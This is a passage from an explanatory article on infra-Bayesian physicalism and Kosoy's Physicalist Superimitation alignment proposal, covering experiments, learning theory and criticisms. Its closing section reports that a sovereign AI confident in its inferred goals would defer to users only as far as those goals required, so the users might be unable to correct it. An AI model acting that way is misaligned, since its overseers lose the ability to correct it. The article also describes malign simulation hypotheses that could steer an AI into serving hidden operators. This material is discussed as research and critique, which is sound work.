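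Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learner in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). Their program stores a belief as a finite list of its corner points, as one can store a polygon by its corners. The infra-Bayesian update never creates new corners, so the list does not grow as evidence comes in.

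In one experiment, the agent chooses between two arms that give a reward with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also occasionally gives a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian agents start with a probability that it is.

| World | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
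|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| Almost certainly risky | Bayesian, correct prior | 9.6 | 4% |
| Almost certainly risky | Bayesian, badly wrong prior | 609.6 | 65% |
| Almost certainly safe | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| Almost certainly safe | Bayesian, correct prior | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent does better than a Bayesian agent only when the Bayesian is confident and wrong. In a safe world, its caution leads to about a hundred times as much regret. The experiment measures regret against the best policy for the actual world, which is a stricter standard than the guaranteed reward in Kosoy's bounds.

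The agent also solves a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the other. It takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, the correct threshold. But the program contains the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the agent learns nothing.

The implementation by Aryal and colleagues handles only problems without a lasting state and with few hypotheses, and they note that its regret still grows in proportion to time. Their agent has no Γ and no bridge transform, so the experiments do not test infra-Bayesian physicalism.

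### Why the proofs do not cover physicalist agents

A year after publishing the physicalist theory, Kosoy reported that she had mostly worked on bandit bounds and had made little progress on physicalism's open problems. Ogren's 2025 revision did not add a learning theory. Researchers first need to define a form of regret that a physicalist agent can keep low, and then prove that some agent does so.

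A bandit problem has no traps, because the agent can try the same arms again in the next round, but the physical world can have them. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, one of which destroys it, and it has no way to tell which. Whatever rule it follows, there is a possible world in which it has at least a 50% chance of pressing the wrong one, however long it has to learn.

Physicalism also makes learning harder, because a learner has to experiment freely and a physicalist agent's experiments can themselves cause harm. The agent experiments by running programs, and its loss depends on which programs the world runs. For example, an accurate enough simulation of how a person would react to torture would be an instance of what the agent wants to prevent. Ogren says that an agent that worries too much about this may be unable to learn, and suggests that it could disregard what it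 runs on one trusted computer.

Any proof would also have to assume that the agent can trust its memory and its computer, as the fair counterfactual does.

### Learning mathematics instead of physics

In her later notes on learning, Kosoy proposed a definition that avoids some of these difficulties. The agent has a fixed prior about the physical world and only has to learn what programs return. Once it has learned enough, it can compute a plan that is nearly optimal for that prior. The agent does not have to experiment on the world, but if the prior is bad, the plan may be bad too.

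The agent has three parts:

- The Simulator is a general-purpose computer that runs programs, such as rough simulations of possible plans.
- The Learner decides which programs the Simulator runs, and reads the results.
- The Controller is another general-purpose computer, connected to the agent's sensors and actions.

During training, the Learner works with the Simulator and has no contact with the outside world. It then writes a program that the Controller runs during deployment. The length of training, τ, measures how much computing the agent can do.

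To evaluate a way of learning, we must decide in which computational universes the agent counts as following it. Kosoy imposes two conditions. For every training time shorter than τ, the Learner's code must output exactly what that way of learning prescribes. For every training time up to and including τ, the whole agent must act on the outside world as it would if the Learner followed the prescription. So at τ itself, only the agent's outward behaviour matters. The agent does not count the side effects of its own computing, so it can experiment freely.

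Ignoring side effects could be dangerous if a program run in training were hostile. Kosoy thinks such a program would be unlikely to learn how to attack anything, because it receives no observations from outside.

The definition also has to allow for chance. A learner often needs to pick its experiments at random, because otherwise the worst case includes a world that behaves differently in exactly the cases the learner checks. But if the world runs a great many copies of the agent, even a very unlikely choice will occur somewhere. Kosoy therefore scores a way of learning μ by

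min over policies π of [ expected loss if the Learner follows π at time τ + d(π, μ) ],

where d is the total variation distance between π and what μ prescribes at that time. Suppose μ makes a harmful choice with probability 0.01, and the loss is 1 if any copy makes it. With thousands of copies, the loss from μ itself is close to 1. A policy that never makes this choice has a loss of 0 and is only 0.01 away, so μ gets a score of at most 0.01.

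Kosoy then requires that regret shrink towards zero as computing time grows, even when measured only over the cases in which the agent exists. Without this restriction, the requirement could be almost trivial to meet. For example, if the world runs the agent with probability 0.001, an agent that learned nothing could have a regret of at most 0.001.

Learning time should depend on how complex the true hypothesis is and how much computing it takes to test it. The agent does not have to learn anything about programs that never halt.

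#### Learning and updateless choice

Updateless choice conflicts with learning, as it did with logical induction. An example is counterfactual mugging in which the predictor uses a digit of π instead of a coin. Paying looks like a good bet until the agent calculates the digit and learns that it could never have won.

Kosoy expects her agents to pay if the predictor uses a new digit each time, but not to keep paying if it reuses the same digit. She considers this a reasonable answer to Demski's worry that the two requirements are incompatible. She also suspects that, after enough repetitions, the agents will do what functional decision theory recommends, provided that small changes in their probabilities cause only small changes in a predictor's behaviour. She has not proved either claim or specified exactly what counts as a new digit.

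Her notes define what it would mean to learn but don't give an algorithm that does it. They also assume that any program that halts will run quickly once τ is large enough. So even a proof that some agent meets the definition would not show that it could be built with realistic computing resources.

### A theory that few people can read

Complaints about the mathematics began soon after the 2021 post. One LessWrong reader was interested in the subject but declined to review the post because infra-Bayesianism confused him. He said he faced a "giant wall of math" with no intuition for it, and thought that material for complete beginners would bring many more people into the discussion. Another reader praised the discussion section but forgot what the symbols meant soon after reading their definitions. A third worried that Kosoy and Appel kept making things too complex, and asked for an explanation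 with almost no mathematics.

Kosoy replied that Appel was working on a textbook and pointed out the post's list of notation. She also answered individual questions in plain language, including the one about the red and green rooms. Since then, Gelb's introductory series and Ogren's post, which readers can follow without having read the original, have made the theory more accessible. Ogren considers a significant part of the 2021 post obsolete, including its long discussion of monotonicity.

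Kosoy now calls the theory Formal Computational Realism, a name she thinks is closer to the terms academic philosophers use. She thought "infra-Bayesian" could be confusing because the theory is partly frequentist. She also says the theory can be seen as a rejection of physicalism, since it treats a physical theory as meaningless without beliefs about what programs return.

Few people work on infra-Bayesian physicalism, and its main results come from Kosoy, Appel, Szűcs and Ogren. Somewhat more people work on infra-Bayesianism as a whole. Aryal and colleagues, for example, are a team of fifteen, most of them supervised by one mentor in the SPAR research programme. Appel and Kosoy had funding from MIRI and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, among others.

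Because the theory is hard to read, few people can check it, and any mistakes are more likely to survive. Apart from Szűcs's doubts about the bridge transform, infra-Bayesian physicalism has had little of the detailed scrutiny that Matolcsi gave to infra-Bayesianism.

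## The proposed use in AI alignment

Kosoy developed the theory as part of her work on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people want them to. Treating this problem mathematically requires first defining what it means for an AI to have the same goal as a person. This is hard with Cartesian agents, because each agent's goal is about its own actions and observations. A robot observes camera images, while a person sees, hears and feels. Their loss functions apply to different things, so they can't be compared directly, and there is no natural way to translate one into the other.

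All physicalist agents have loss functions on the same set, the pairs (y, α). An AI has the user's goal if its loss function equals the user's. If the user's goal is selfish, an AI that copied it directly would pursue its own happiness. The AI's loss function must therefore be defined in terms of the user's program, so that the AI cares about the user's experiences as the user does.

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) defines an AI as aligned if it approximately minimizes the user's expected loss, calculated with the user's own beliefs. An AI that starts from those beliefs can still make better decisions than the user, because it has more evidence and more computing power. If it started from very different beliefs, it might settle on a hypothesis that the user would never accept, and act on it with disastrous results.

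### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy first called her proposal for meeting this criterion PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), later Physicalist Superimitation, and more recently computational superimitation. Superimitation means taking another agent's policy and pursuing the same goals better than that agent does. For example, a superimitator of a weak chess player would work out that the player wants to win, and would play better moves instead of repeating the player's blunders as an imitator does.

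The proposal specifies what the AI should optimize but gives no algorithm for doing so. The simplest version has one user, and the AI carries out the first three steps separately for each hypothesis in its prior.

| Step | What the AI does | Role of the bridge transform |
|---|---|---|
| Find the agents | Lists the programs that the world runs and that behave like agents | Determines which programs run |
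| Identify the user | Picks the agent in closest two-way contact with the AI | Determines which programs affect which others |
| Infer the goal | Finds the loss function that best explains the user's program | None |
| Choose a policy | Averages over the hypotheses, using each one's own user | Determines what would run under each policy |

#### Finding agents and their goals

Watching a person does not reveal what they would have done in situations that never arose. The boundary between the person and the environment is also unclear, and could be at the muscles, the nerves or the surface of the brain. An AI that receives signals from sensors on someone's muscles might learn to serve the sensors instead of the person. Kosoy hopes to avoid these problems by having the AI look for the person's program among the programs the world runs. The program determines what the person would do after any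 history, including histories that never occur. The original bridge transform never rules out that a program runs, so an AI that used it would have to look for agents whose programs certainly run.

To decide whether a program is an agent and what its goal is, the AI uses the physicalist intelligence defined by Kosoy and Appel. For each possible goal, it calculates the program's intelligence relative to that goal and subtracts the number of bits needed to describe the goal. The goal with the highest score is the most probable, and each extra bit of score doubles a goal's probability.

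Subtracting the length of the goal's description rules out the trivial answer that a program's goal is to do exactly what it does, which it achieves perfectly. Suppose it takes 500 bits to describe the goal of winning at chess, and only one in 2²⁰⁰⁰ policies drawn from a simplicity prior plays as well as a certain program. The score for this goal is then 2,000 − 500 = 1,500. The goal of making exactly the moves the program makes takes as many bits to describe as the program's policy, say 2,600. The program's intelligence relative to that goal cannot be much higher than 2,600, so the score is at most about 0.

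The result depends on which policies the AI uses for comparison. One reader pointed out that if every possible sequence of actions had the same weight, a person who made more choices than there are bits in a description of their brain would seem to have the goal of doing whatever that brain does. The simplicity prior avoids this because it limits the intelligence of a policy that is easy to describe.

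The worse an agent is at achieving its goal, the harder it is to infer the goal this way, because more goals fit its behaviour. If the agent were perfect, its goal might be clear, but the AI could not improve on its choices. The benefit of the AI's extra computing power therefore has to outweigh the harm from its mistakes about the goal. Even a perfect agent's behaviour may fit more than one goal. Kosoy conjectured that two goals with the same ideal policy must be nearly equivalent, but the conjecture turned out to be false as stated. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves open whether another version is true.

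#### Identifying the user

The world contains many agents that the AI should not serve, such as animals, other AIs and people who died long ago. PreDCA first narrowed the candidates to precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI's program from running by following a different policy. The engineer who starts the AI is a precursor, but so is a cat that could have chewed through the power cable. The AI would then have had to use a rough model of what a human is to sort the precursors.

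This definition has a difficulty like the one in the five-and-ten problem. If a hypothesis makes it certain that the engineer started the AI, only the empty contribution remains when the AI supposes that the engineer did not. Kosoy suggested that the AI also consider less informative versions of the hypothesis that leave the engineer's choice open.

The later version identifies the user by how closely they interact with the AI. The AI starts in a room with the user, who sees everything on its screen, while a camera shows the AI much of what the user does. The two affect each other almost immediately, and no other agent has such a short causal loop with the AI. To find out which programs affect which, the AI can apply the bridge transform twice. The first application gives the facts about a chosen group of programs, and the second treats those facts as the physical state. The resulting α shows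 which programs influence whether the chosen group runs. The AI discards any hypothesis with no user or more than one, and the designers have to make sure that the room contains no other agents.

The AI infers the goal the user had before the AI began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants. The drawback is that the AI keeps serving that earlier goal even if the user's values later change, unless the goal itself allows for such changes.

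#### Combining the hypotheses

In the simplest version, the AI chooses the policy with the best average result over all hypotheses, each with its own user. Kosoy does not think this is the best way to combine them, partly because it does not allow for acausal trade. She suggests using that policy as the starting point for Nash bargaining, which maximizes the product of the possible users' gains. An option that gives two possible users 0.3 each (a product of 0.09) then beats one that gives them 0.7 and 0.1 (a product of 0.07). How the AI should serve a group of real people is still an open question.

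### Simulations designed to mislead the AI

A malign simulation hypothesis is the idea that the agent lives in a simulation whose operators want to use it for their own ends. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described how such hypotheses could take over a Cartesian agent. They could be simpler than the true hypothesis, which needs long bridge rules. A simulation hypothesis could predict everything correctly until an important moment, and then make a prediction that leads the AI to do what the operators want. The operators don't have to exist, as long as the AI thinks they probably do. Infra-Bayesian physicalism removes the need for bridge rules, so the true hypothesis no longer has this penalty and simulation hypotheses should lose much of their advantage. But this hasn't been proved, and nobody has calculated how much weight they would keep.

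Kosoy's second argument depends on the AI being close to the user. If someone simulates the AI's surroundings to deceive it, the simulation has to include the user in detail, because the AI observes the user closely. If the user is also a physicalist agent, the user's program runs in the simulation too, and the user should find the simulation about as plausible as the AI does. The AI would then not act on a belief that the user would reject. Cartesian agents can disagree much more, because each assumes that its own point of view is special. For example, an influential person has more reason than an obscure one to suspect that someone is simulating them.

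The general claim, called the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, is that two physicalist agents in the same universe will come to similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. The conjecture is informal. Physicalist agents do not revise their hypotheses as they make observations, so a formal version first needs a definition of what they believe after observing. Kosoy has also noted that a proof may have to assume that the agents have similar goals. This could make the argument circular, because the AI is supposed to get its goal from the user by this method.

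The operators might also simulate the user so crudely that the user would not recognise the simulated person as themselves. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* replies that the simulation has to be good enough to fool the AI, and that the AI's search for agents could also accept crude copies.

Another approach would be to exclude simulations from the prior. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy proposes a field called metacosmology, which would study what kinds of universe have simple laws and intelligent life, and what their inhabitants would want. In principle, this knowledge could help designers build an "atheist prior" that gives simulation hypotheses no weight. She expects this to be very difficult, and warns that the knowledge could expose people to blackmail by potential simulators.

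One reader of the PreDCA proposal argued that unwanted goals could arise in the procedure that searches for hypotheses, as well as in the hypotheses themselves. No real machine can check every hypothesis, and something harmful could develop in the shortcuts it takes. Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm that mathematicians had proved, or at least conjectured, to converge to the correct hypothesis. This part of the proposal therefore relies on a learning theory that physicalism still lacks.

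### Harm inside the AI's own reasoning

An AI might predict people by simulating them in so much detail that the simulated people can suffer, which alignment researchers call mindcrime. An ordinary Cartesian agent has no reason to avoid it. A physicalist agent treats a person's program the same whether it runs in a brain, in a data centre or as part of the agent's own reasoning, so its loss function can count running that program on a painful input as harm.

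The agent can still learn something about people without running their programs in full. For example, it can know that a stranger would hate to be burned without knowing exactly what the stranger would think and feel. α then excludes some outputs of the stranger's program but contains many others, so the world runs the program only partly. An agent that wants to avoid mindcrime can use such rough estimates.

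This works only under the 2025 revision, because without it the monotonicity principle would keep the agent from counting a simulated torture as harm. Even then, exactly repeating a painful experience that someone has already had would add no loss. If the agent disregards what it runs on one trusted computer, as Ogren suggested to make learning possible, it also disregards any mindcrime it commits there.

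### Whether people fit the model

The proposal assumes that a person is an agent with a program and a goal. Many people object that humans are irrational and have no consistent goals. Kosoy answers that people often behave differently once they learn about an irrational habit, which suggests that the habit was a mistake rather than something they wanted. She also argues that anyone who asks whether an AI is good or safe already assumes that people have values, at least approximately. She compares such values to the Sun's centre of mass, which astronomers find useful even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the Sun.

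This is a good answer to the claim that the question makes no sense, but a weaker defence of the method, because an approximation that works in ordinary life may fail when a very capable system optimizes for it. A person might also consist of several competing agents, or want different things at different times. Kosoy thinks these agents might cooperate and so behave like a single one, and that otherwise the theory may need extending. She prefers to start with the simplest model and see where it fails.

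The proposal also needs an answer to whether people are physicalist or Cartesian agents. If they are Cartesian, the AI could be transcartesian and treat the user's point of view as special, or it could translate the user's goals into physicalist ones. In 2023, this translation meant that the AI would ignore the user's wish for certain programs not to run, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* offered only the hope that the AI would have little reason to run them. The 2025 revision removes this obstacle, but the agreement conjecture still covers only physicalist users.

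### The distance from today's systems

Physicalist Superimitation requires an AI whose decisions follow from an explicit rule and a prior over hypotheses. Today's leading systems are trained neural networks, with no explicit list of hypotheses and no separate step at which designers could insert the user's goal. Kosoy has noted that modern reinforcement learning may not clearly separate learning about the world from choosing actions, although her argument about unwanted goals relies on this separation.

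Ogren speculates that AI systems, including language models, may come to behave like physicalist agents as they develop. He reasons that the theory solves several problems it was not designed to solve, which suggests it describes something fundamental about agents. This is weak evidence about trained models, because it concerns only the theory.

In 2023 Kosoy described the proposal as an informal model. She expected it to develop first into a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions, and then into a model that people could build under ideal conditions, for example if all other work on AI capabilities stopped for a hundred years. A real implementation would take further work and might or might not resemble deep learning. She gave the foundations priority over the proposal, and thinks the case for a mathematical theory of agents is much stronger than the case for this use of it. One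 reviewer of the agenda suggested that its open problems would be a good task for automated alignment researchers.

### Handing power to an optimizer

Matolcsi rejects the aim of building a "sovereign" AI, one that acts on its own judgement to maximize some goal, on the basis of many philosophical assumptions. Infra-Bayesian physicalism makes several disputed ones, such as that a second identical experience adds nothing. Any mistake in these assumptions would affect everything a sovereign AI did.

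Kosoy has acknowledged that once the AI was confident that it had identified the right people and their goals, it would defer to them only as far as those goals required. If it had made a mistake, the user might not be able to correct it. She thinks that good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce this risk, but she considers corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction, too unnatural a concept to formalize easily. She also believes that it is easier to align a full sovereign than a superhuman AI that its designers try to confine to narrow tasks.

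Kosoy regards the proposal as a research direction that might eventually justify enough confidence to build a sovereign AI, but said the field was not close to that point. She told Matolcsi that she was not calling for anyone to build one on the first philosophical assumptions that came to mind. She would first want a detailed mathematical theory, with its assumptions tested by computational experiments and against knowledge from physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.

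In a later statement for herself and the research group CORAL, she added that they would want to build scaled-down models and study them with interpretability tools based on the theory. She said they would support a global moratorium on AI that applied to them too. Without one, they would not commit to waiting for academic consensus. They would go ahead once the theory was well developed and tested, if other projects were about to build an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause.
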